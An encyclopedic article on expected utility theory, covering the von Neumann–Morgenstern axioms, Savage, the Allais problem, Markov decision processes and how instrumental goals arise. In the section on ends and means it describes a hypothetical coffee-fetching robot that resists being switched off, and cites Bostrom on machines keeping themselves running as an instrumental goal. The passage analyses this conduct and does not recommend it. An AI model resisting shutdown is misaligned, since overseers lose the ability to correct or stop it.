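# Expected utility maximisation and an agent's secondary objectives

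## Final goals, means and expected utility

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of its options. It then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Economists use the rule to model buyers and investors, philosophers debate it as an account of rational choice, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to describe machines that pursue goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to whatever ends one has. Its critics point to infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

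An agent that maximises expected utility tends to pursue things that its final goal doesn't include. A walker who only cares about staying dry looks for an umbrella, and a delivery robot needs electricity. Secondary objectives like these are things worth having or doing because they help with something else. The mathematics of expected utility took its modern form in the 1940s, and since 2007 several researchers have tried to use it to predict which secondary objectives a capable machine would have.

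### The parts of the model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually a person. AI researchers apply the word more broadly to anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. An agent has options, which are the things it can do, and faces states of the world, which it cannot control. An option and a state together produce an outcome.

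The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands (utility 10), then dry with an umbrella (5), and least like to be wet (0).

| Option | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
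| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column comes from the formula

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

in which A is an option, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | A) is its probability if the agent chooses A. Leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. A list of possible outcomes with a probability for each is a lottery, even when nobody sells tickets. To go out without the umbrella is to accept a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of walking dry and unburdened.

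Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of an agent's preferences, whatever those are, rather than of money or pleasure. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had already distinguished utility from money in 1738, when he argued that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper should refuse. The chances and sums are the same for both men, so the sums must be worth different amounts to them. Preferences can also concern other people. A parent who would die to save a child has a utility function that ranks the child's survival above the parent's own.

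The numbers also have to carry more than a ranking. Suppose that the walker minds rain less, so that being wet has utility 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking dry and free 8. The order of the three outcomes is the same as before, yet taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, and the advice reverses. What matters is how large the gaps between outcomes are relative to one another. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves those relative gaps alone and never changes which option wins. (A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 sets out when an agent's preferences allow such numbers at all.)

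Probabilities in the model usually stand for the agent's degrees of belief, though some theorists prefer objective chances. On the first reading, an agent who falsely believes it will stay dry can maximise expected utility by leaving the umbrella at home, and still get wet. Philosophers also disagree about how to read P(o | A) in unusual cases where a choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as an earlier prediction of that choice. Where the state is independent of the choice, as the weather is of whether the agent takes an umbrella, the main readings give the same answer.

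### Ends and means

The umbrella example contains two kinds of preference. The walker values staying dry for its own sake, so the walker's preferences among outcomes are non-instrumental. The preference for taking the umbrella is instrumental because it depends entirely on how the umbrella affects the outcomes. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and the utility function represents it. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal.

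The distinction is much older than decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it by repeatedly asking why something is good, a line of questioning that goes back to Aristotle. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they have what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If each thing derives its goodness from the next, the chain has to stop at something that doesn't derive its goodness from anything else.

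Moral philosophers ask what is worth pursuing for its own sake. The expected utility model keeps the distinction between ends and means but leaves out that question, because it represents only what a particular agent values. A final goal can therefore be trivial or mad. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an agent could still be very good at choosing means to that goal.

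Whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on the agent, and one thing can be both. Most people value their own survival for its own sake and also need to be alive to do the other things they care about. Bostrom points out that a designer could build a machine that places no final value on its survival. Such a machine still has an instrumental reason to keep running if its goal lies in the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist.

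Writers also call an instrumental goal a "secondary objective", a "subgoal" or a "drive". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "drive" in 2008 for tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems. Bostrom finds the word short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People who file their tax returns to stay out of trouble have an instrumental goal, but hardly anyone would say they have a drive to fill in forms. The objection seems right, and "instrumental goal" is the safer term.

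*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for telling a means from a side effect. An agent acted in order to bring about an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make the different action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could have the money without a fire, he would no longer want the fire, so the money was his aim. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

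The same test identifies the intermediate steps of a plan. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose final goal is to fetch coffee. To do so, it gets beans, works the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Each of these is an instrumental goal because, if it were certain to happen anyway, the robot could change its plan and skip that step. The robot does not need to be given a fear of being switched off, since in this example it resists because getting the coffee depends on it.

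### A robot with a parcel

The value of a means can be calculated in a simple case, such as a robot with one parcel to deliver. The robot's utility is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility equals its probability of delivering on time. That probability is 0.6 with a low battery and 0.9 with a full one.

Two robots about to set off are identical except that one has a full battery and the other a low one. Their expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The difference of 0.3 is the instrumental value of a full battery, before subtracting any utility lost or risked in charging it. This number depends on the utility scale. If the designer had scored success as 10 instead of 1, the instrumental value would be 3, but it would still be three tenths of the difference in utility between failure and success.

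Now suppose that the battery is low and the charger lies off the route. The probability that the detour leaves enough time for the delivery is 0.8. A decision tree sets out the problem in chronological order.

```
[CHOICE]
├─ set off now ──── (chance)
│                   ├─ 0.6  parcel on time          utility 1
│                   └─ 0.4  parcel not on time      utility 0
│
└─ charge first ─── (chance)
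                    ├─ 0.2  no time left            utility 0
                    └─ 0.8  time left ─── (chance)


├─ 0.9  parcel on time        utility 1


└─ 0.1  parcel not on time    utility 0
```

The robot picks a branch at the point in square brackets. At the points in round brackets the branch is random, with the probabilities shown, and every path ends in an outcome with a utility. The tree is solved by working backwards from the outcomes. The last chance point on the charging branch has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot reaches it with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets a utility of 0, so charging first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Setting off now has an expected utility of only 0.6, so the robot charges first.

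Nothing in the robot's utility function refers to batteries. The designer specified a goal about a parcel, and the trip to the charger follows from that goal and the facts about batteries and time. Charging also passes the test for a means. If the robot were guaranteed a full battery, setting off at once would be worth 0.9, and the robot would have no reason to make the detour. Suppose the detour also wears down the robot's tyres a little, without affecting the delivery. A guarantee of equally worn tyres would not make leaving now any better, so the wear is a side effect.

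If the detour leaves enough time with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, charging is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This is less than the 0.6 from setting off now, so the robot leaves with its battery low. A full battery is still worth 0.3, but the risk of running out of time now takes 0.36 off the value of a full-battery delivery, up from 0.18. Charging therefore brings a net loss of 0.06 instead of a net gain of 0.12. The switch comes where the probability of having enough time is two thirds, since two thirds of 0.9 is 0.6.

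So an agent can value a thing and be right not to pursue it. Bostrom makes the same qualification about better technology, since an agent has to weigh its benefits against the time and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already has. The point is easy to see in a decision tree with two branches, but it is easier to miss in general arguments about what intelligent agents would want, where people can move from "this would be useful to the agent" to "the agent will pursue this" without noticing the difference.

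In many problems an agent must choose more than once, so it needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it may meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens on his way home to Ithaca. He would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail on. But he foresees that once he has heard them he will choose to stay on the island for ever, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. The ropes are a means of getting home because they take away his option to stay. Having more options usually helps an agent, but Ulysses does better with fewer because he cannot trust his later self to choose well.

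### What the goal and the surroundings determine

The robot's means can be calculated from a complete tree and a complete utility function, but the result can depend on details of the goal that look minor. In the earlier case, the detour leaves enough time with probability 0.6. Suppose now that a late parcel is worth 0.5 rather than nothing, and that a robot with a full battery that has missed the deadline still delivers the parcel with probability 0.9. Charging first then scores 0.54 for on-time deliveries plus 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 for late ones, or 0.72 in total. If the robot that leaves at once either delivers on time or fails altogether, its score stays at 0.6, so charging first is better. The same is true for any late-parcel value above one sixth. Knowing only that the robot prefers on time to late and late to never is therefore not enough to predict whether it will visit the charger.

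In other respects the goal hardly matters. If the robot were carrying a pizza or a blood sample instead of a parcel, and the probabilities were unchanged, the calculation would give the same result. An observer who didn't know what the robot was carrying could still predict the trip to the charger in the first case. This is the idea behind Bostrom's suggestion that one may be able to infer something about an agent's more immediate objectives without detailed knowledge of its final goals, by looking for reasons that would arise under a wide range of such goals.

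The range does not include every goal, though. If the robot instead gets utility 1 when the parcel fails to arrive on time, and it has only the same two options and again a 0.6 chance of having enough time, a full battery has negative value because it makes on-time delivery more likely. The robot still goes to the charger, because the detour wastes time. Charging first gives it a 0.46 chance of failing to deliver on time, compared with 0.4 if it leaves at once. Someone watching it recharge would probably draw the wrong conclusion about why.

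Researchers have proved theorems about how much one can infer about an agent's instrumental goals from its utility function and environment, and how much one can infer without knowing the utility function. They still disagree about how strongly the fact that something is useful supports predicting that agents will pursue it.

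## From preferences to a utility function, 1944–1954

The umbrella example assigned the walker utilities of 10, 5 and 0. With real agents, we can observe only their choices, so anyone who wants to use the expected utility formula has to derive the numbers from those choices. In the early 1940s many economists doubted that this was possible. A person can tell that she likes tea better than coffee, but she has no obvious way to say by how much. Economists therefore worked with indifference curves, which connect bundles of goods that a person finds equally good and require only a ranking.

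In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern answered these doubts by comparing utility to heat. People first knew heat only as one body feeling warmer than another, and the numerical scale came later, when physicists studied how gases behave. Gambles could provide a numerical scale for utility. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk might be offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup that will contain tea or milk, depending on a coin toss. If she takes the coffee, then coffee is closer to tea than to milk on her scale, so her choice reveals something about the size of her preferences.

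### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem starts from a few conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences. Textbooks now usually give four, and the versions below follow Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where 0 < p < 1. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

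| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences don't run in circles |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q, pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C | A good enough chance of A makes the risk of C worth taking, and a poor enough chance does not |
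| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p and C | Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change the preference |

Continuity is a substantive assumption, not just a technical one. Let A be ten pounds, B one pound and C death. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for the extra nine pounds violates the axiom, but someone who crosses a road to collect the ten pounds probably doesn't, since crossing carries a small risk of death.

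None of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is called "independence", but the condition is implicit in their notation. Each letter stands for a utility rather than a lottery, so two lotteries that an agent finds equally good share a letter, and either can replace the other inside any larger lottery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were least sure of the completeness axiom. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two options nor call them equally good. They thought a theory without the axiom was possible, with several numbers for each option instead of one, but found it complicated and did not develop it. They defended the axiom by arguing that indifference curves already depended on it, so economists who used the curves had no grounds to object.

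The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function U such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least as high as that of B. (Some later writers defend the axioms by arguing that others could drain money from an agent who breaks them through a series of trades, a "money pump".)

### Building the scale

We can find the walker's utilities by offering a gamble. The best outcome, being dry with free hands, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, being wet, gets 0. For the outcome in between, being dry but carrying the umbrella, we offer the walker a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The walker prefers the gamble if p is 0.9 and would rather carry the umbrella if p is 0.1. The utility of carrying the umbrella is the value of p at which the walker is indifferent. Continuity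 guarantees that this value exists, and we can find it by narrowing the range.

The walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0 prefers to leave the umbrella at home only if the chance of the best outcome is above 0.5. For the walker who minds rain less, with utilities 8, 4 and 2, the threshold is (4 − 2) / (8 − 2), or one third. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so the first walker should take it and the second should leave it.

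The same gambles give an outline of the proof. Take any lottery, and replace each of its outcomes with the gamble between best and worst that the agent finds equally good. By independence, the agent doesn't mind the replacement. The result is a lottery in two stages that can only end in the best outcome or the worst, and its overall probability of ending in the best is

Σ P(o) × U(o)

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. If a lottery gives the first walker an even chance of carrying the umbrella or being dry with free hands, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, so it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

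One questionable step in the argument treats a two-stage gamble as equal to a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. A person who enjoys suspense might disagree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed this and asked whether they had proved too much. They concluded that their axioms excluded a separate pleasure in gambling, and that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The theorem therefore shows how to construct numbers so that averaging them reproduces a person's choices. It does not show that people carry some quantity of satisfaction in their heads and average it.

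The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we choose other numbers, with the best still above the worst, the answer p for an outcome x determines its new utility:

U(x) = U(worst) + p × (U(best) − U(worst))

Only two numbers can be chosen freely, and the agent's answers determine the rest. So any two utility functions that represent the same preferences are related by V = aU + b, with a greater than 0. This positive linear change is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, and it doesn't alter any of the agent's choices.

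A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, and neither does the claim that one outcome is twice as good as another. The numbers also cannot be compared between people, as von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

### Probabilities from preferences

This construction requires the agent to be given the probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities to be frequencies in a long run of trials, which suits dice and roulette wheels, but few of the uncertainties that people face come with such frequencies. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for them (Savage, 1972). He set out seven postulates about preferences and developed from them a theory of both utility and "personal" probability, which measures an individual's degree of belief.

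Savage's agent chooses between "acts" (options) that lead to "consequences" (outcomes). Savage proved that if the agent's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over consequences, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. The utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

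A person's preferences between bets can reveal her beliefs. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £100 if a ball drawn from a bag is red. The bag holds 100 balls, and she is equally willing to bet on any of them, so she gives each a probability of 0.01. If she is indifferent between the two bets when 60 balls are red, her probability of rain is 0.6.

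This works because £100 is worth about the same to her in either weather. If the prize were an umbrella, she might bet on rain even if she thought it unlikely, because an umbrella is more useful when it rains. The value of the prizes therefore must not depend on which state occurs.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a way around this difficulty in an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* describes the problem as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Ramsey began with "ethically neutral" propositions, which an agent doesn't care about in themselves. Let N be one, and suppose the agent prefers a holiday to a day at work. If the agent is indifferent between "holiday if N, work if not" and "work if N, holiday if not", it must think N exactly as likely as not. This gives an even-odds gamble without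 any assumption about coins. Ramsey could use the gamble to measure the agent's utilities, and then use those to measure its other beliefs.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he should buy even without knowing who will win. More generally, when two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them.

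Savage called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a "small world", according to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). A small world is roughly a problem whose possibilities the agent can think through in advance. Binmore complains that Savage's successors use the theory everywhere.

### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people make in a way that no utility function can represent. Both can be described with a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets. The first choice is between 1A and 1B, and the second is between 2A and 2B.

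| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The common answers are 1A and 2B. People take the certain million over a gamble with a 1% risk of nothing. In the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of winning for a much larger prize.

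Let the utility of nothing be 0. Choosing 1A over 1B then implies that

U($1m) > 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.10 × U($5m)

or, after subtracting 0.89 × U($1m) from both sides, that 0.11 × U($1m) is greater than 0.10 × U($5m). Choosing 2B over 2A implies the opposite, that 0.10 × U($5m) is greater than 0.11 × U($1m). No values for the two prizes satisfy both. It doesn't help to suppose that a fifth million matters less than the first, since the contradiction arises however much or little the extra money is worth.

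The common answers violate the independence axiom. The options in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11. On the other 89 tickets, both options pay a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under both independence and the sure-thing principle, a prize shared by both options should not affect the choice, so anyone who chooses 1A should also choose 2A.

One reply is that the axioms describe how a rational agent ought to choose. A person who sees the table may decide that one of her answers was a mistake, as she might if she found an error in her arithmetic. This reply defends the theory as a standard, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular agent meets it. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour from a utility function needs evidence that the agent obeys the axioms, at least approximately.

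Other theorists conclude that we should drop independence rather than correct the common answers. In rank-dependent utility theory, for example, an agent gives a weight to the chance of getting each prize or better, and that weight can differ from the probability. Suppose that a million is worth 1 and five million 1.5, and that chances of 10%, 11%, 99% and 100% have weights of 0.15, 0.16, 0.90 and 1. Option 1B is then worth 0.90 × 1 for the chance of at least a million, plus 0.15 × 0.5 for the chance of the larger prize, or 0.975, which is less than the 1 from taking 1A. In the second choice, 2A is worth 0.16 and 2B is worth 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225. The agent can consistently choose 1A and 2B, as most people do, because going from 100% to 99% lowers the weight by 0.10, while going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.01.

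*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* treats theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as the most compelling arguments that rational choices maximise expected utility, because they start from modest and plausible conditions. The Allais problem weakens these arguments because many people are drawn to answers that contradict one of those conditions, and a theorem can be no more convincing than its premises.

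### What the numbers stand for

There are two ways to interpret the utility function of an agent that satisfies the axioms. On the behavioural reading, it summarises the agent's choices, while on the mentalistic reading it describes something real in the agent that causes those choices. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, finds that economists usually adopt the behavioural reading and philosophers the mentalistic one. He argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that the behavioural reading is indispensable when using the theory to say how agents should choose.

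Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses the simplest behavioural view, which treats what an agent chooses and what it prefers as the same thing. This view avoids speculation about hidden states, but it implies that a chess player who carelessly leaves her queen to be taken has revealed a preference for losing it. It also prevents utility from explaining choice, because saying that tea has higher utility for someone would only mean that she chooses tea.

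A further difficulty is that utility functions that fit the same past choices can predict different future ones. An observer might see a delivery robot take the main road rather than the back road on a hundred mornings. A utility function that gives the main road 1 and the back road 0 fits this record perfectly. If the main road has always been faster, so does a function that gives 1 to arriving on time. When roadworks make the main road slow, the first function predicts that the robot will still take it, while the second predicts that it will switch. To prefer one function as a guide to the next morning, the observer has to suppose that something in the robot produced the earlier choices and still determines what it does.

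Bales argues that, for predicting AI systems, it doesn't matter whether a system calculates expected utilities or only behaves as if it did. He interprets preferences as dispositions to choose, which go beyond a record of behaviour because they cover choices the agent has not yet made. The mentalistic reading requires nothing more when the aim is prediction, so the two positions are compatible, although they look opposed. The robot need not store a number for each outcome, provided that some lasting feature of it makes its choices follow the pattern.

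The theorems don't show that the numbers match any such feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites several philosophers who make this point about Savage's theorem, and adds that another formula might fit the same agent's psychology better. An alternative formula is easy to construct. It replaces the first walker's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 with 2 to the power of each, which gives 1,024, 32 and 1. Instead of averaging, it raises each number to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Taking the umbrella scores 32, and leaving it scores 1,024^0.4 × 1^0.6 = 16. This rule agrees with expected utility in every possible choice, so observing the walker's choices could not show which calculation, if either, the walker performs. The encyclopedia still presents expected utility as the best explanation of preferences that fit it, which is a reasonable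 inference but goes beyond what the theorem proves.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want decision theory to explain choices by beliefs and desires should side with the economists and interpret the preferences in its models behaviourally. Most philosophers in the field share that explanatory aim, and infer from it that the preferences must be mental states. If Thoma is right, the symbols in the model do not refer to the causes that the observer of the robot needs, though those causes are real.

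### Which outcomes are ends

The theorem assigns a utility to every outcome on a list that someone has to write first. Since Savage, it has been standard to set out a decision as a table of actions, states and outcomes. In an example from a handbook chapter by Thoma, a person is deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy, and one outcome is "Life on a boat, storm damage". Most people object to storm damage because of what it leads to, such as wet bedding and repair bills. A longer table could list those consequences instead, and the theorem would still apply.

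An agent's choices between gambles may not show which of its goals are final and which are instrumental. Suppose an experimenter offers the parcel robot of the previous section gambles over four things: a parcel certain to arrive on time, a parcel certain not to, setting off with a full battery, and setting off with a low one. The robot's answers give these utilities of 1, 0, 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. Its preferences satisfy the axioms, and the battery gets a utility in the same way as the parcel does. Another robot, designed to value full batteries for their own sake, could give exactly the same answers.

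A more detailed list of outcomes can separate the two robots. If each outcome records both whether the parcel arrived on time and how much charge is left at the end, the first robot is indifferent between outcomes that differ only in charge, while the other still prefers a full battery. But the first robot may want the parcel to arrive on time only because punctual deliveries earn good ratings from customers. The experimenter could add ratings to the list and test that too, but would have to stop somewhere. The modeller decides where to stop, so the distinction between final and instrumental goals is an assumption added to the preferences. Ward and colleagues' test for whether something is a means doesn't remove this assumption, because it starts with a utility function over a given list of outcomes.

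Changes in a robot's surroundings provide some evidence of whether it values a full battery only as a means. If heavy traffic cuts a fully charged robot's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, the utility of setting off with a full battery falls to 0.3 on the same scale. The natural explanation is that the battery was only a means and has become less useful. But since only relative differences in utility are meaningful, the figures also fit a robot that now values batteries less for their own sake. To rule that out, an observer has to assume that the robot's final goals stayed the same while its circumstances changed. This is plausible for a delivery robot, but its preferences alone don't establish it.

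A modeller can also describe outcomes too finely. One can defend the common answers to the Allais problem by saying that, because of regret, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely winning nothing. If these are two different outcomes, the answers no longer conflict with independence. Regret is real, and a good description of the problem may well need to include it. But if modellers may split outcomes whenever the axioms fail, the theory can fit any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing.

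Von Neumann and Morgenstern settled the matter by assumption. They called their approach to utility opportunistic, and for most of the book they assumed that everyone in the economy aims at money, which they treated as identical with whatever satisfaction a person wants. Money is about the clearest example of something people want for what it brings. Treating it as the end does little harm when analysing a single bargain, but it would mislead anyone predicting what the same people would do after prices doubled. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also placed all events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future, to avoid the problem of preferences between different periods. The robot has to charge before it can deliver, and a model with only one moment cannot represent that order.

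## How means acquire value from ends, 1957–1999

A robot that charges before it delivers makes two choices in order, and charging is useful only because it lets the robot deliver. In the early 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed a general method for such problems, which he called dynamic programming. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, began with the obvious approach of listing every possible sequence of decisions, working out what each one yields and picking the best, which soon becomes impractical. Two options at each of 50 stages give more than a quadrillion sequences. A sequence fixed in advance also cannot respond to chance events along the way.

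Bellman saw that the agent needs only a policy, not the whole sequence. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting situation. An agent can therefore solve the last stage first and work backwards, as in the parcel robot's decision tree.

One of his examples contains an instrumental goal, though he didn't use the term. A machine can dig in either of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. Each time, it either extracts a fixed share of the gold left in that mine or extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. The owner wants as much gold as possible before the machine breaks. Suppose a turn in Anaconda gives a 0.5 chance of 100 kilos, a turn in Bonanza gives a 0.9 chance of 50, and there is time for one turn in each. Anaconda has the higher expected yield, 50 kilos against 45. But starting there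 gives an expected total of 50 + 0.5 × 45 = 72.5 kilos, while starting in Bonanza gives 45 + 0.9 × 50 = 90. The owner should start in Bonanza because the machine is more likely to survive it. If there were time for only one turn, Anaconda would be the better choice, because the machine's survival would be worth nothing.

### Markov decision processes

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied a factory machine that sometimes makes defective items or breaks down. At each stage the operator can keep producing, inspect a possible source of trouble, or replace parts. Researchers now call this kind of model a Markov decision process, or MDP. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, defines an MDP as having five parts, which the table illustrates with a delivery robot.

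| Part | Symbol | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| States | s | Location, battery level and time left |
| Actions | a | Drive on, or turn off to the charger |
| Transition probabilities | P | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action |
| Rewards | R | 1 for delivering on time, 0 for every other step |
| Discount factor | γ | How much a reward one step later counts, such as 0.9 of its size |

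The state has to contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future, as the University of Washington's *Markov Decision Problems* explains. If the robot's motor fails more often after a long climb, the state has to include the motor's temperature as well as the robot's location and battery level.

The agent's utility for a whole course of events is the discounted total of its rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. This assumes a particular form for the utility function, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require utility to build up step by step. The value function gives the expected discounted total from each state under a given policy. For the best policy, it satisfies Bellman's equation:

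V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state and s′ is a possible next state. The square bracket adds the reward for moving from s to s′ to the discounted value of being in s′. The sum averages this over the possible next states, weighting each by its probability if the agent takes action a. The maximum selects the action with the highest average. Bellman's 1957 version had no discount factor and instead counted down a fixed number of stages.

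Means get their value from the term γV(s′). Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, open a door with it and walk through to a goal. The last step brings a reward of 1, the others bring nothing, and γ is 0.9. The agent can gain nothing more after it reaches the goal.

| State | Reward for the next step + 0.9 × value of the next state | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| Holding the key | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
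| Start | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |

The reward function gives no reward for holding the key, so the state of holding it has a value of 0.9 only because of the reward behind the door. The instrumental value of the key itself depends on what the agent could do without being given it. An agent at the start that can fetch the key in one step gains 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 from being handed it. If the agent had no other way to get a key, it would gain the full 0.9. An agent that already has a key gains nothing from a second one.

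Whether the agent goes for the key also depends on how patient it is. Suppose it can instead take an immediate reward of 0.7 at the start and finish. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the door is worth 0.81 from the start, so the agent goes for the key. With a factor of 0.8, that route is worth only 0.64, so the agent takes the 0.7.

How long a means keeps its value depends on whether the agent can recover from losing it. Bellman's main theorem of 1957 covers systems in which every state can follow every other with at least some minimum probability, whatever the agent does. The best total reward then grows at the same steady rate per stage from every starting state. However long the process runs, the advantage of a good start stays below a fixed limit. A factory that starts with a worn machine eventually produces at the same rate as one that starts with a new machine. The gold-mining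 machine, however, breaks for good, so its owner loses all the gold it would have dug later.

### The value of money

Economists use the same reasoning for money. Suppose a consumer's utility from x kilos of rice and y kilos of fish is √(xy). Rice costs 1 a kilo, fish costs 4, and she has 40 to spend. Her best choice is to spend half on each, buying 20 kilos of rice and 5 of fish, which gives a utility of √100 = 10.

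Economists call the highest utility that a consumer can reach with a given income and given prices her indirect utility. Amherst College's *The Cobb-Douglas Functions in Consumer Theory* derives a formula for a family of utility functions that includes this one. For √(xy) it reduces to

V = income / (2 × √(price of rice × price of fish))

which here is a quarter of her income. Each further unit of money therefore adds 0.25 to her utility. It makes almost no difference which food she spends a small extra sum on, because at the best purchase the next unit of money brings the same gain on every good, as MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain. Near her present basket, fish adds utility four times as fast per kilo as rice, but it also costs four times as much.

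The 0.25 depends on both her tastes and the prices. If both prices double and her tastes stay the same, she can buy only half as much, and a unit of money adds 0.125. *Chapter 3. Classical Demand Theory* points out that a larger budget adds nothing to a consumer's utility when her budget doesn't limit what she buys. For example, someone who wants one bowl of rice a day and can already afford two gains nothing from more money.

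Her attitude to financial risk also comes from her utility for food. Since her indirect utility is proportional to income, she is indifferent between 40 for certain and an even chance of 20 or 60. A neighbour whose utility is the square root of hers, (xy)^¼, ranks every basket in the same order and buys the same food at any prices, so their shopping alone would not reveal that they differ on the gamble. He turns it down because its expected utility for him is about 3.05, while a certain 40 gives him a utility of √10, or about 3.16.

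### The value of information

An agent can have a reason to find something out without being curious. The operator of Bellman's factory machine inspects it because he may then replace a part before it fails. The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined this kind of value, the value of information, in 1966. It is the highest expected utility that the agent can reach if it observes something before choosing, minus the highest it can reach without observing it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws on Howard's definition to develop a graphical test for when information is useful.

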